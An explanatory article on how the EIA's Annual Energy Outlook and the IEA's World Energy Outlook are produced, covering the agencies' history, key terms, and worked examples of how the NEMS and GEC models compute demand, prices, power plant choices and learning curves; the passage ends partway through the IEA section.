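# The long-term energy outlooks of the EIA and the IEA: how they are made, what they claim, and what critics say of their models

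## What are the two outlooks, and what do their basic terms mean?

The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) and the World Energy Outlook (WEO) are regular publications on how energy supply, demand and prices could develop over the coming decades, currently to 2050. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, produces the AEO, which covers the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, produces the WEO, which covers the world. Both agencies calculate their figures with large computer models and publish several alternative futures. Governments and companies use these figures for planning. The agencies say the figures are not statements about what will happen, although the press often reports them that way.

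### Two agencies, one oil shock

Both agencies have their origins in the oil embargo of 1973. Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States that October and cut supplies to its allies, and the average US crude price rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974. Lawson, Holt and Ratner (2020), in *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, a study for the US Congress's research service, describe how the crisis exposed the poor state of federal energy data. At least eight agencies collected energy data, and much of their oil data came from reports that oil companies filed voluntarily. One witness told the Senate in 1974 that the government was "woefully ignorant of basic energy facts". Congress set up the EIA in 1977 and gave it the power to compel energy companies to report.

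It also gave the agency unusual legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section, the President appoints the Administrator with the Senate's consent, but the Administrator doesn't need approval from anyone else in the Energy Department to collect or analyse information. No official anywhere in the US government has to approve the substance of the agency's "statistical or forecasting technical reports" before publication, though the EIA prefers that people not call the AEO a forecast. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* rates the EIA's professional autonomy as the strongest of any federal statistical agency.

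This protection has limits. Congress still sets the budget, and the American Statistical Association estimates that the EIA has lost 14% of its purchasing power since fiscal year 2009. The founding law also provided for a yearly outside audit of the agency's performance, but Congress abolished the audit in 1995. Legal independence does much to stop a minister from changing a projection they dislike, but it can't ensure that the projection is good.

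Oil-importing industrial countries founded the IEA in November 1974 to secure their oil supplies. According to the IEA's own history, its first tasks included setting up a system for responding jointly to a supply disruption. The entry rules still reflect that origin. According to the IEA's *Membership* page, a candidate must belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and must hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. The IEA now has 32 members, and it projects the effects of policies that these members write. Their ministers also set its mandate, which they widened in 2022 to include guiding countries towards energy systems with net-zero emissions.

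The two agencies share data. The United States is a member of the IEA, and the EIA sends the IEA American data and uses IEA data in its own international statistics. Lawson and colleagues point out that organisations that share data can still produce different projections because they process the data differently.

### What each outlook covers

The law requires the EIA to report every year on energy consumption and supply, which it does in the *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO). The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), released on 8 April, contains a central case and ten variations on it, all running to 2050. The central case assumes that current law stays unchanged, and the variations alter assumptions such as economic growth, the amount of recoverable oil and gas, or the cost of low-carbon power plants. The EIA lists federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations as users.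 Lawson and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency must use EIA projections of fuel volumes when it carries out the federal biofuel mandate. Firms that sell energy forecasts also feed the AEO into their own models, which makes some of its use hard to see.

The WEO has appeared every year since 1998. In *IEA*, an article in the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) calls it one of the most influential yearly contributions to understanding where the global energy system is heading. The latest edition, WEO-2026, came out in November 2026. Its three main scenarios differ mostly in policy. One counts only policies already in force, another adds policies that governments have firmly developed, and the third works backwards from a climate goal. The model behind them divides the world into 29 regions, 16 of them single countries, and calculates year by year to 2050.

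Two other EIA publications are easy to confuse with these. The International Energy Outlook is the EIA's own projection for the world and uses a different model from the AEO. The Short-Term Energy Outlook is published monthly and covers the next one to two years, and the EIA does call it a forecast.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

A **projection** is the result a calculation gives if stated assumptions hold. For example, a household that takes home $4,000 a month, pays $1,500 in rent and spends $2,000 on everything else saves $500 a month. If none of that changes, it will have saved $60,000 in ten years, ignoring interest. If the rent instead rises by 3% a year, it will have saved about $34,000. A **scenario**, which the EIA calls a "case", is a full set of assumptions together with the projection that follows from it.

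A **forecast** is a statement of what its author thinks is most likely to happen, so neither figure is a forecast until someone says which assumptions they believe. If the household expects rent rises of around 3%, its forecast is $34,000. The $60,000 is still calculated correctly, but it assumes that rents don't change.

In this example, the pay and the rent are **exogenous**, meaning that the household supplies them as inputs, and the savings are **endogenous**, meaning that the calculation produces them. An exogenous quantity can become endogenous. If the household adds a rule that it eats out less whenever its savings fall behind, the calculation works out "everything else" instead of taking it as an input.

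A projection can miss because an assumption failed or because the calculation was wrong. A household's budget projection, for example, may miss because the rent rose when the household had assumed it would not, or because the household left out a tax bill that follows from its own figures. Only the second kind of miss shows a fault in the method. An agency whose projection misses can always say that its assumptions did not hold, but this is a fair defence only if the failed assumptions caused the miss.

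Economic growth is probably the most important exogenous input in both outlooks. The EIA takes it from a commercial model by S&P Global, in three versions that range from 1.2% to 2.2% a year. GDP is not wholly exogenous, because the EIA feeds its own energy results back into that model until the two agree. But the EIA says that it cannot adjust the growth rate in small steps and has to work from those three versions. Lawson and colleagues describe the figures that the EIA buys as forecasts, so a projection can contain someone else's forecast. For the WEO, the IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model* lists economic growth, population change and technological developments as the main exogenous drivers. Energy prices are both inputs and outputs.

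The IEA's assumptions about the 2026 war in the Middle East are a clearer example. According to *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), the agency's guide to its scenarios, the IEA assumes that limits on exports from the Gulf ease going into 2027 and that ships pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of that year. The IEA's analysts chose that date rather than calculating it with an energy model, and they added a separate case of how the world would manage without the strait.

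The AEO2026 leaves out the war. Most of its cases take account of events and laws only up to December 2025, and the EIA projects an oil price below $70 a barrel through 2030, in 2025 dollars. Anyone who reads that as a forecast has to reconcile it with what the IEA, as Evans reports, calls the "largest energy shock in history". As a projection, it describes an oil market in which the shock never happened. It can still be useful, for example as a baseline for measuring the shock, but it is a much weaker claim about the price of oil in 2027 than a forecast would be.

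### A few energy terms

**Primary energy** is energy as people first take it from nature, such as coal from a mine or crude oil from a well. Power stations, engines and boilers lose a large part of it as waste heat. Van der Leun (2026), in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*, quotes the IEA's figures for 2025. The world used 670 exajoules of primary energy, and about 470 reached final users. Their equipment converted about 275 exajoules, or 41% of the primary energy, into useful energy, meaning the motion, heat or cooling that people wanted.

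Primary energy can therefore fall without people having to go without. An electric car needs less energy than a petrol car for the same trip, so switching to electric cars can lower the total even while traffic grows. Useful energy is meant to avoid this problem, and WEO-2026 is the first edition to give it much emphasis. But useful energy can't be metered. The IEA estimates it with its own model, from data on more than 200 kinds of equipment, so even the figure for a past year is partly a model result. Van der Leun also criticises the measure for counting as useful all the electricity that moves a heavy electric SUV on a short errand, although an electric bicycle could have made the trip with a fraction of it.

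The EIA measures energy in quads (quadrillion British thermal units), and one quad is about 1.055 exajoules. US consumption has stayed between 88 and 99 quads a year for about three decades. That is roughly a seventh of current world consumption.

**Capacity** is the most power that a plant can deliver at one moment, in watts. **Generation** is the electricity that it delivers over a period, in watt-hours. A one-gigawatt plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours. The percentage of this maximum that a plant actually generates is its **capacity factor**. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, and a solar farm of the same size in a sunny place, at 25%, generates about 2.2. A projection can therefore be close on solar capacity and far off on solar generation, or the reverse, so anyone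 comparing past outlooks with events has to say which of the two they are comparing. Since 1992 the U.S. Code has required the EIA to publish both every year for renewable electricity.

**Levelised cost** is the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's whole life. To calculate it, add up all the costs of building and running the plant, add up all the electricity that it will generate, and divide the first by the second, after discounting both so that later years count for less:

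$$\text{levelised cost} = \frac{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t E_t/(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost in year $t$, $E_t$ the electricity generated in that year, and $r$ the discount rate, roughly the return that investors demand. Suppose that, for each kilowatt of capacity, a solar farm costs $1,000 to build and $20 a year to maintain, and generates 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year for 30 years. Its electricity costs about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at a discount rate of 7%, but about 3.2 cents at 3%. The choice of discount rate therefore strongly affects how solar compares with a gas plant, where more of the cost is fuel that the owner pays for later.

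Levelised cost also does not reflect when electricity is delivered, even though a kilowatt-hour at noon in a region full of solar panels is worth less than one on a winter evening. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025) therefore includes a "value-adjusted" version.

### Where the models came from

The American models began with Project Independence, President Nixon's plan to end US reliance on imported oil. In 1974 analysts at the Federal Energy Administration, whose information office later became the core of the EIA, built a model to examine the plan. One part estimated how much energy people would buy at given prices, and another estimated how much producers would supply. The computer alternated between the two parts until their estimates matched. The EIA's present model, the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), still works broadly this way. Its design draws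 heavily on a 1992 report by the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists and engineers, which favoured separate modules for the different parts of the energy system. The EIA has rebuilt parts of NEMS many times since. For the AEO2025 it moved most of the code that connects the modules from Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, to Python.

The IEA has based its projections on its own models since 1993, when it began using the World Energy Model (WEM), which simulates energy markets. About ten years later it added a second model, with much more detail on individual technologies, and ran the two in parallel. It first combined them in 2021, for a study of how the world could reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The merged model, called the Global Energy and Climate Model (GEC Model), has been its main tool since 2022, according to the IEA's *Global energy and climate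 model* (2022).

Most of the WEO's track record comes from the WEM, which the IEA no longer runs in its old form. A poor projection from 2010 is therefore evidence about the WEM and the people who chose its inputs, and how far it applies to the GEC Model depends on what the merger changed. NEMS has a more continuous history, but the same caution applies to any module that the EIA has since replaced.

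### Two questions

The EIA describes the AEO2026 as a set of tools for "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions", and the IEA asks readers not to regard any single WEO scenario as a forecast. If they are right, checking a figure against what later happened is only part of evaluating an outlook. A reader first has to ask which assumptions the figure depends on and whether anybody thinks them likely. A reader also has to ask whether the model supports the claim that the figure would follow from those assumptions. It may follow from them through a reasonable picture of how people and markets behave, or somebody may have fixed it in advance with a limit or an input that few readers ever see.

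## How does the EIA's model turn assumptions into a projection?

NEMS consists of about fifteen modules, each covering one part of the American energy system, such as homes, refineries or coal mines. The demand modules calculate quantities from prices, and the supply modules calculate prices from quantities. Like its predecessor of 1974, NEMS runs the two sides in turn until their results match. It then repeats the process for each following year to 2050.

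### What comes from outside

The two largest inputs are the world oil price and economic growth. The EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) lists both among the "externally developed" assumptions. In the AEO2026's central case, GDP grows by 1.7% a year, according to the EIA's *Case Descriptions*. The low-growth and high-growth cases differ from the central case mostly in productivity. Output per hour grows by 1.4% a year in the low-growth case, 1.9% in the central case and 2.4% in the high-growth case, while population growth varies only between 0.1% and 0.4%.

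The EIA can turn off the feedback between NEMS and the S&P Global model. The projected economy then follows the same path whatever happens to energy.

Many other quantities are partly exogenous and partly endogenous:

| Quantity | How NEMS gets it |
|---|---|
| World oil price | Exogenous path |
| GDP, employment, interest rates | S&P Global's model, adjusted for the energy results if the switch is on |
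| Laws, taxes, pollution limits | Exogenous |
| Power plants under construction, announced closures | Exogenous, from companies' reports to the EIA |
| Other new plants and closures | Endogenous |
| Today's cost of building a plant | Exogenous, from engineering consultants |
| Later cost of building a plant | Endogenous, but at exogenous learning rates |
| Prices of gas, coal, electricity and petrol | Endogenous, given the oil price |
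| Energy use and carbon dioxide emissions | Endogenous |

### One model year

When NEMS starts on 2035, its residential module begins with the houses and equipment left over from 2034. Some furnaces and fridges have worn out and need replacing, and new houses need a full set of equipment. Households choose only this new equipment and keep the rest, so demand in the model responds slowly to prices. If a water heater lasts 13 years, fewer than a tenth of households pick a new one in any given year.

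The module compares the devices on sale by purchase price and running cost. For example, an ordinary furnace might cost $3,000 and burn $900 of gas a year, while an efficient one costs $4,000 and burns $750. The extra $1,000 saves $150 a year, a return of 15% (ignoring that the furnace eventually wears out). The choice depends on the **hurdle rate**, the return the model assumes buyers require before they choose a more expensive but more efficient device. Most buyers choose the efficient furnace at a hurdle rate of 7%, but few do at 30%. The EIA uses high rates to imitate real buyers, who often pass up savings like these, though critics dispute the values. The module divides sales among the devices with a logit function, a formula that gives every option some share and cheaper options a larger one.

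The other demand modules work similarly. The commercial module sorts building owners into groups with different hurdle rates and restricts some of them to equipment that uses the same fuel or the same technology as before. The industrial module represents individual production steps in a few heavy industries, such as steel and cement. For most other industries, it reduces the energy needed per unit of output along a preset path. The transport module divides new car sales among petrol, hybrid and electric models according to price, fuel cost, range and other features, and it uses people's incomes and the cost of fuel to calculate how far they drive.

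The electricity module takes the resulting demand for power and works out which plants run. According to the EIA's *Electricity Market Module of the National Energy Modeling System* (2025), it first converts demand from nine groups of states to 25 electricity regions, using fixed historical shares. It then sorts the hours of the year into nine blocks, with three for each of three seasons. Within a season, one block covers the 1% of hours with the highest demand, one the next 49% and one the lowest half. These blocks are too coarse for modeling batteries and solar panels, where the order of the hours matters, so a submodule called ReStore works through 576 representative hours, from one weekday and one weekend day for each month.

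In each block, plants with low running costs run first, and more expensive ones follow until supply meets demand. Neighbouring regions trade when one can generate more cheaply than the other and the power lines have spare capacity. The module then sets electricity prices. In the 11 regions where the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) treats supply as fully regulated, customers pay the average cost of generation. In competitive regions, they pay the running cost of the most expensive plant in use, plus a payment for keeping enough capacity available. A rise in gas prices therefore reaches customers faster in Chicago, where supply is competitive, than in Florida, where it is regulated.

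The fuel supply modules take in demand for gas and coal from power stations, along with demand from all other users. One module calculates how much oil and gas producers extract. The EIA's *Natural Gas Market Module* (2025) documents another, which represents the pipelines and local networks that carry gas across North America. Coal prices depend on mining costs, labour productivity and how close the mines are to full output. A refinery module calculates the lowest-cost way to turn crude oil into petrol, diesel and other products. It takes its supply curves for crude oil and imported products from an international module.

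By this point the supply modules have produced new fuel prices, which probably differ from the prices the demand modules started with.

### Gauss-Seidel iteration

NEMS deals with this mismatch by **Gauss-Seidel iteration**, a standard method for solving many equations at once. It solves one equation while holding all the other quantities at their latest values, puts the answer into the next equation, and repeats the cycle until the answers barely change.

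A market with one fuel is enough to show it. Suppose that buyers want $q = 100 - 2p$ units at price $p$, and that producers need a price of $p = 10 + 0.2q$ to supply $q$ units. Start with a guess of $p = 10$. Buyers want 80 units at that price, but producers need a price of 26 to supply 80 units. At 26, buyers want only 48 units, and for that amount producers need 19.6. The next rounds go like this:

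| Round | Quantity $q$ | Price $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 60.8 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 55.7 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 57.7 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 57.2 | 21.4 |

The values converge to $q = 57.1$ and $p = 21.4$, where the two lines cross. Each round multiplies the remaining error by −0.4, the product of the two slopes (−2 and 0.2), so every overshoot is smaller than the last.

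NEMS does the same with thousands of prices and quantities. In the notation of the EIA's *Integrating Module of the National Energy Modeling System* (2025), module $i$ calculates its result $x_i$ in round $k$ from the newest results available:

$$x_i^{k} = g_i\left(x_1^{k}, \dots, x_{i-1}^{k},\; x_{i+1}^{k-1}, \dots, x_n^{k-1}\right)$$

Modules earlier in the sequence have already delivered their round-$k$ results, and those later in the sequence still have results from the round before. The year is finished when every variable passes the test

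$$\left|\frac{x_i^{k} - x_i^{k-1}}{(x_i^{k} + x_i^{k-1})/2}\right| < \varepsilon$$

where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is typically about 1% for regional figures and smaller for national economic ones. The example passes a 1% test in round 7, where the quantity changes by 0.6% and the price by 0.3%. NEMS then runs one more round to check that the solution is stable.

The EIA expects the method to find an equilibrium because supply curves slope upwards and demand curves slope downwards, but those slopes aren't always enough. If producers in the example needed $p = 10 + 0.6q$, each round would multiply the error by −1.2, so the swings would grow. In round 2 buyers would want minus 16 units. **Relaxation** fixes this by moving only part of the way towards each new value. Moving the price halfway each time gives 34, then 31.6, then 31.8, and the market settles with buyers taking 36.4 units.

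Relaxation has limits too, because several modules choose the cheapest option from a list, so a tiny change in price can move a whole block of demand from one fuel to another. The calculation may then swing between two answers forever, and relaxation can at best shrink the swings until they fall within the tolerance. NEMS also caps the number of rounds. If it reaches the cap, it lists the variables that failed the test and goes on to the next year anyway. The published figures are therefore approximate solutions of the model's equations. If two cases differ by half a percent in some regional figure, the difference may come from the solution method and have no economic meaning.

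### Expectations about future prices

A planner who builds a gas plant in 2035 has to estimate gas prices in 2050, which NEMS hasn't calculated yet. The EIA has programmed three ways to make that estimate. Under myopic foresight, planners assume that current prices will last. Under adaptive expectations, they extend the trend of the past few years. Under perfect foresight, they expect the prices that the model will later produce.

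The electricity module uses perfect foresight for fuel prices. To do this, NEMS runs all the years to 2050, stores the prices, then runs again using them as the planners' expectations. The new expectations change which plants get built, which changes the prices, so NEMS has to repeat the cycle, usually for a total of four or more. According to the EIA, four cycles of the version used for the AEO2023 take 14 to 18 hours on its servers.

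NEMS grades how closely each cycle's results match those of the previous cycle. An average change of 0.5% or less gets an A, 5% gets a C, and 15% or more fails. Cycling stops when the average grade of the three worst years is high enough, or when the run reaches its maximum number of cycles.

"Perfect" is slightly misleading, because the planners correctly foresee the model's future, which may be quite different from the real one. The method does ensure consistency, since nobody in the AEO builds a plant based on gas prices that the same AEO contradicts. But the model leaves out a common problem in the real world, where investors misjudge fuel prices and are stuck with the wrong plants for decades.

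The planning period is 30 years, so to evaluate a plant that opens in 2045, NEMS needs gas prices for 25 years after the projection ends. For those years it uses a formula in which the price rises as producers use up the resource and reaches a preset target when total output reaches a preset level. In the AEO2022 the target was $9 per thousand cubic feet, in 1998 dollars. The prices assumed for the 2050s and 2060s therefore affect which plants the model builds in the 2040s.

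### How the model chooses new power plants

Once in each model year, the electricity module decides what to build. It only decides on plants beyond those that companies already have under construction. The method is a linear program, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of options that satisfies a list of conditions. It minimises the present value of all costs over 30 years:

$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{30} \frac{\text{construction}_t + \text{operation}_t + \text{fuel}_t}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

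The main conditions are that supply covers demand in all nine blocks, that each region keeps some capacity in reserve above its peak demand, and that emissions stay within legal limits. The model also limits how much new wind and solar capacity a region can add and how much of its generation can come from them. These limits can matter a lot if costs alone would favour more wind and solar.

Costs differ by region. In the AEO2026, the EIA puts an onshore wind farm at $1,478 per kilowatt in the northern Great Plains and at $4,335 in northern California. Turbine makers and builders are short of materials and labour, so the EIA also raised its cost estimates by about 40% for simple gas turbines and by about 20% for combined-cycle gas plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a steam turbine. Construction costs then rise and fall with an index of metal prices.

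The discount rate $r$ is another input. The EIA assumes that developers borrow 60% of the money at an average of 5.7% and raise the rest from shareholders who expect a return of 11.1%. After tax relief on the interest, this gives a rate of 7.1%. The EIA adds three percentage points to the cost of both debt and equity for new combined-cycle gas plants and for new coal plants that don't capture nearly all their carbon dioxide. This raises their discount rate to about 9.8%, and the yearly cost of repaying each $1,000 of construction over 30 years from about $81 to about $104.

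The EIA's reason is that future climate policy could shorten the working lives of these plants. That is a reasonable guess about how investors think, but it is somewhat odd in the Counterfactual Baseline, which keeps current law unchanged yet includes a penalty on gas plants for the risk that the law will change. Wind, solar and battery projects carry the same three points, but only while tax credits are available, because new rules on foreign components make it uncertain which projects will qualify for them.

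#### The value-to-cost ratio

The program decides whether to build a plant by comparing its cost with its **value**, meaning the other costs that the power system avoids by having it, so the plant with the lowest levelised cost isn't necessarily chosen. Suppose a solar farm generates at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in a region that already has a lot of solar power, and its midday output saves only 3.5 cents of other costs. Its value-to-cost ratio is 0.88, so the program doesn't build it. A gas turbine that runs for a few evenings a year may cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but if its power is worth 15.6 cents, the ratio is 1.04 and the program builds it. Each extra turbine is worth a little less than the one before, so building continues until the ratio falls to 1. The EIA has published such ratios next to its levelised costs.

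Taken strictly, this rule would give a plant with a ratio of 0.99 nothing at all. But the EIA points out that the cost figures are averages. Where two technologies have nearly the same average cost, each will be cheaper at some sites. After the linear program has finished, a second step therefore moves some of the new capacity to the near misses. For each plant type $i$ that just failed, the module calculates how far its construction cost would have to fall before the program would choose it. A plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt and would win at $950 gets a ratio $v_i$ of 0.95. Market shares then follow from

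$$\text{share}_i = \frac{v_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j v_j^{\,a}}$$

With an illustrative exponent $a$ of 20, a winner with a ratio of 1 would get 74% of the market and a runner-up at 0.95 would get 26%. Plants below a set threshold get no share. Since the AEO2025, the module has applied this step separately to plants that run for much of the year, to peaking plants and batteries, and to wind and solar. A solar farm that narrowly loses to a gas plant therefore can't take any of the gas plant's share, though it can take some from wind.

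The module also closes old plants. A coal or gas-fired steam plant shuts if the system doesn't need it and its costs have exceeded its revenues for at least three years. For a nuclear plant, the period is six years. These closures are in addition to those that owners have announced, all of which the EIA assumes will happen. Announced coal closures after 2025 total 36.2 gigawatts.

### How building makes plants cheaper

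Technologies usually get cheaper as manufacturers and builders gain experience. NEMS represents this with a learning curve:

$$\text{cost} = a\,Q^{-b}$$

Here $Q$ is the total capacity ever built, $b$ sets how fast the cost falls, and $a$ is a constant that makes the curve start at today's cost. (This $a$ is different from the exponent $a$ in the market-share formula.) Doubling $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the **learning rate**, the percentage fall per doubling, is $1 - 2^{-b}$.

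Suppose a technology costs $1,000 per kilowatt after 100 gigawatts have been built and has a learning rate of 20%. Then $2^{-b} = 0.8$ and $b = 0.32$. The cost falls to $878 at 150 gigawatts, $800 at 200 and $640 at 400. Each further 20% reduction requires twice as much new capacity as the last.

The shape of the curve is endogenous only in a limited sense. NEMS calculates $Q$, but the EIA chooses the learning rate, and it lowers the rate as a technology matures. It also sets a minimum fall in cost for each year, which applies even if nobody builds anything. For the AEO2026 the main values are:

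| Technology | Cost per kilowatt (2025 dollars) | Fall in cost per doubling | Minimum fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm: panels | 1,484 for the whole plant | 20% once, 10% for five doublings, then 1% | 0.77% |
| Solar farm: everything else | (included above) | 10% for five doublings, then 1% | 0.38% |
| Battery storage | 1,521 | 20% once, 10% for five doublings, then 1% | 0.77% |
| Onshore wind | 1,712 | 1% | 0.19% |
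| Large nuclear reactor | 8,255 | 5% for three doublings, 3% for five, then 1% | 0.77% |

NEMS applies learning to each component of a plant, then averages the results by each component's share of the cost. Panels make up 38% of the cost of a solar farm and everything else 62%. If the capacity of both doubled once, panel costs would fall by 20% and other costs by 10%, so the farm would cost $0.38 \times 0.8 + 0.62 \times 0.9 = 0.86$ of its starting level, a drop of 14%. Rooftop panels count towards the total capacity for panels, and electric car batteries towards the total for batteries. Several kinds of plant use the same gas turbine, so building any of them makes the turbine cheaper for all.

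For onshore wind, the minimum yearly cost reduction probably matters more than the learning curve. It lowers the cost by about 5% over 25 years. With a learning rate of 1%, total capacity would have to double five times, to 32 times its present level, to produce the same fall. The cost of wind power in the AEO2026 is therefore close to a fixed time trend, although the documentation describes it as learning. Similarly, the minimum reductions for nuclear power add up to nearly a fifth by 2050, even if no new reactors are built.

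For wind, solar and batteries, the EIA also counts capacity built in other countries as experience, but gives it less weight because some costs, such as local labour, don't carry over to the United States. The figures for future foreign capacity come from its International Energy Outlook of 2023. If other countries build faster than that outlook projected, the AEO2026 will understate how much experience the industry gains.

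Three other adjustments push costs up:

- **First-of-a-kind plants.** Engineers tend to underestimate the cost of designs that nobody has built yet. The EIA therefore adds 10% to the first small modular reactor, which raises its cost from $8,937 to $9,831 per kilowatt, and 5% to a large reactor of a new design. The surcharge shrinks with each unit and disappears after four.
- **Worse sites.** Wind and solar developers use the windiest or sunniest land near power lines first. A multiplier raises the cost of later projects in a region as the good sites fill up.
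- **Fast building.** The linear program has room for a penalty on rapid growth. The EIA divides new capacity into "short-term supply steps", each with its own construction cost and its own limit in gigawatts, so a rush to build one type of plant can push the program on to dearer steps. The AEO2026 electricity assumptions don't state any surcharge for this.

### What changed in the AEO2025 and AEO2026

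The EIA published no AEO in 2024 and used the time to rebuild parts of NEMS. The AEO2025 was the first edition with a separate hydrogen module. This module uses hourly electricity prices from ReStore to calculate when electrolysers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, would run. The electricity module includes their power use in the demand it has to meet, and its options for new power plants now include turbines that burn hydrogen.

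A second new module covers carbon dioxide that power stations and factories capture. It calculates what happens to the gas, including pipeline transport and underground storage, and passes the resulting cost or payment back to the modules that project whether plants will capture it. According to the EIA, a smaller submodule within the electricity, refinery, and oil and gas modules did this in the AEO2023 version. The EIA also replaced its oil and gas supply module with the Hydrocarbon Supply Module.

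The move from Fortran to Python affects how the model's parts fit together more than what they calculate. NEMS used to run as a Fortran program. Now a Python program runs the model and calls the older Fortran modules, and the two share data in memory. The EIA has also moved most of the calculations for choosing power plants from Fortran to AIMMS, a commercial optimisation package. These changes make the code easier to maintain, which also matters to outsiders because the EIA has put a version of it online and plans to replace NEMS.

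Most of the AEO2026 changes to the electricity module are new inputs. They include the higher price of gas turbines; the 2025 tax law, which ends the credits for wind and solar power early; and the financing surcharge that came with the law's rules on foreign components.

All this makes it harder to compare editions. If hydrogen output or gas-fired capacity differs between the AEO2023 and the AEO2026, the cause may be a new law, a new cost estimate or a new module, and the published tables don't separate their effects. To isolate one cause, somebody would have to run the new inputs through the old model, or the old inputs through the new one.

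## How does the IEA's model build its scenarios?

The GEC Model covers the whole world but works in roughly the same order as NEMS. It estimates demand for the services people use energy for, selects equipment to provide them, adds power plants and fuel supply to match, and feeds the resulting prices back into the first step. In some scenarios, the IEA sets the starting conditions and runs the model forward from them. In others, it sets the result first, such as net-zero emissions in 2050, and looks for a path to it.

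### The parts of the model

The IEA describes the GEC Model as a simulation "with elements of optimisation". A simulation calculates an outcome from rules for how buyers, builders and producers behave. An optimisation, like the linear program in NEMS, searches for the cheapest outcome. Most of the GEC Model is a simulation that runs in Vensim, a commercial program. A few parts, including the hydrogen and liquid biofuel modules, use TIMES, a program that finds the cheapest mix of technologies. The modules are "soft-linked", meaning they run separately and pass results to each other.

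The model has four groups of modules. The end-use modules cover industry, transport, buildings and agriculture. The power module covers electricity and heat. Other transformation modules cover refineries, hydrogen and biofuels, and the supply modules cover the production of oil, gas, coal and bioenergy. All of them work in yearly steps, though the IEA adds hourly models for electricity. The model uses the 29 regions for demand, but 113 regions for oil and gas supply and 34 for coal supply.

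Some of these parts come from the two older models, the WEM and the Energy Technology Perspectives (ETP) model. Optimisation runs of the ETP model still inform how the GEC Model divides steel, cement and other heavy industry among production methods. According to the IEA, the transport module combines the WEM with the older Mobility Model, and for aviation the agency uses a model from University College London. Overall, the GEC Model simulates energy markets, much as the IEA says the WEM did. The WEM's track record is therefore probably still relevant to the GEC Model, though less so for electricity, because the IEA built its first hourly power model for the WEO-2016 and a much more detailed one for the WEO-2023.

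### From population and income to demand

The calculation starts with population and GDP, both set outside the model. In the 2025 edition, the latest for which the IEA has published full documentation, population follows the middle projection of the United Nations and rises from 8.1 billion in 2024 to 9.6 billion in 2050. According to the IEA's *Macro drivers* (2025), GDP growth to 2030 follows the International Monetary Fund, at 3% a year. After that, it follows forecasts by the consultancy Oxford Economics and the Solow growth model, a standard formula that derives output from labour, capital and productivity. Growth to 2050 averages 2.6% a year. For the United States it averages 1.9%, compared with 1.7% in the central case of the AEO2026. Over 25 years, the IEA's higher rate makes the American economy about 5% larger.

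The IEA uses the same GDP path in every scenario. It accepts that energy policy affects growth, but uses one path so that readers can compare energy choices against the same economic background. This assumption means that nobody can use the scenarios to show whether a fast transition would help or hurt the economy.

The end-use modules then turn people and income into **energy services**, such as tonnes of steel, kilometres of travel or square metres of heated floor. They mostly do this with statistical relationships from past data. For car ownership, the relationship is an S-shaped curve called a Gompertz function:

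$$V = y\,e^{\,a\,e^{\,b\,G}}$$

$V$ is the number of cars per 1,000 people, $G$ is GDP per person, and $y$ is the saturation level, the highest value that $V$ can approach in the region. The negative numbers $a$ and $b$ set how quickly ownership rises towards that level. If $y = 600$, $a = -5$ and $b = -0.08$, with $G$ in thousands of dollars, a country has 63 cars per 1,000 people at an income of $10,000, 219 at $20,000, 489 at $40,000 and 595 at $80,000. The effect of growth depends on a country's starting income. Doubling income from $20,000 adds 270 cars per 1,000 people, and doubling it again adds 106.

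The IEA estimates the three parameters from each region's history and adjusts them for factors such as population density. The data are probably enough to estimate $y$ quite well for a rich country, but not for a country at the bottom of the curve, so there the IEA uses the shape of the curve from countries that are further along. Projected car ownership in much of Africa or South Asia therefore depends on the judgement that these places will follow a path others have taken.

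The buildings module is simpler. It multiplies a measure of activity, such as floor space, by the energy service needed per unit, and adjusts the result for fuel prices and incomes. For heating and cooling, it also accounts for the warming in each scenario, so it projects more demand for air conditioning in scenarios with higher emissions.

### How the model chooses equipment

The model keeps track of existing cars, boilers and factories by age, as NEMS does, and only has to choose equipment for replacements and growth. It divides new purchases with logit functions or with Weibull functions, which do a similar job. For cars, the formula is

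$$\text{share}_j = \frac{b_j\,P_j^{\,r}}{\sum_k b_k\,P_k^{\,r}}$$

where $P_j$ is the yearly cost of owning and driving type $j$, $r$ is a negative exponent that sets how strongly buyers react to cost, and $b_j$ is a weight based on the type's share in the base year.

The weights can change the projected shares considerably. Suppose a petrol car costs $6,000 a year and an electric car $5,500, with an illustrative $r$ of −5. With equal weights, electric cars would take 61% of sales. If the weights are instead the starting market shares, say 80% for petrol and 20% for electric, electric cars get only 28% despite being cheaper. A formula like this captures real obstacles, such as habit and a lack of chargers. It can also keep a new technology's projected share low after those obstacles are gone, unless the modellers change the weight or add something else that speeds up sales.

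The IEA calls cost "one important criterion" and also tracks the sales plans of the 20 largest carmakers and governments' dates for ending petrol car sales. In buildings, the model sets upper and lower limits on each technology's share to represent policies, availability and market barriers. For lorries, it assumes that owners buy a fuel-saving device only if it pays for itself within one to three years, depending on the region. With a three-year limit, a $3,000 device has to save at least $1,000 of fuel a year. Like the EIA's high hurdle rates, this assumption makes buyers in the model reject many energy-saving investments that appear profitable.

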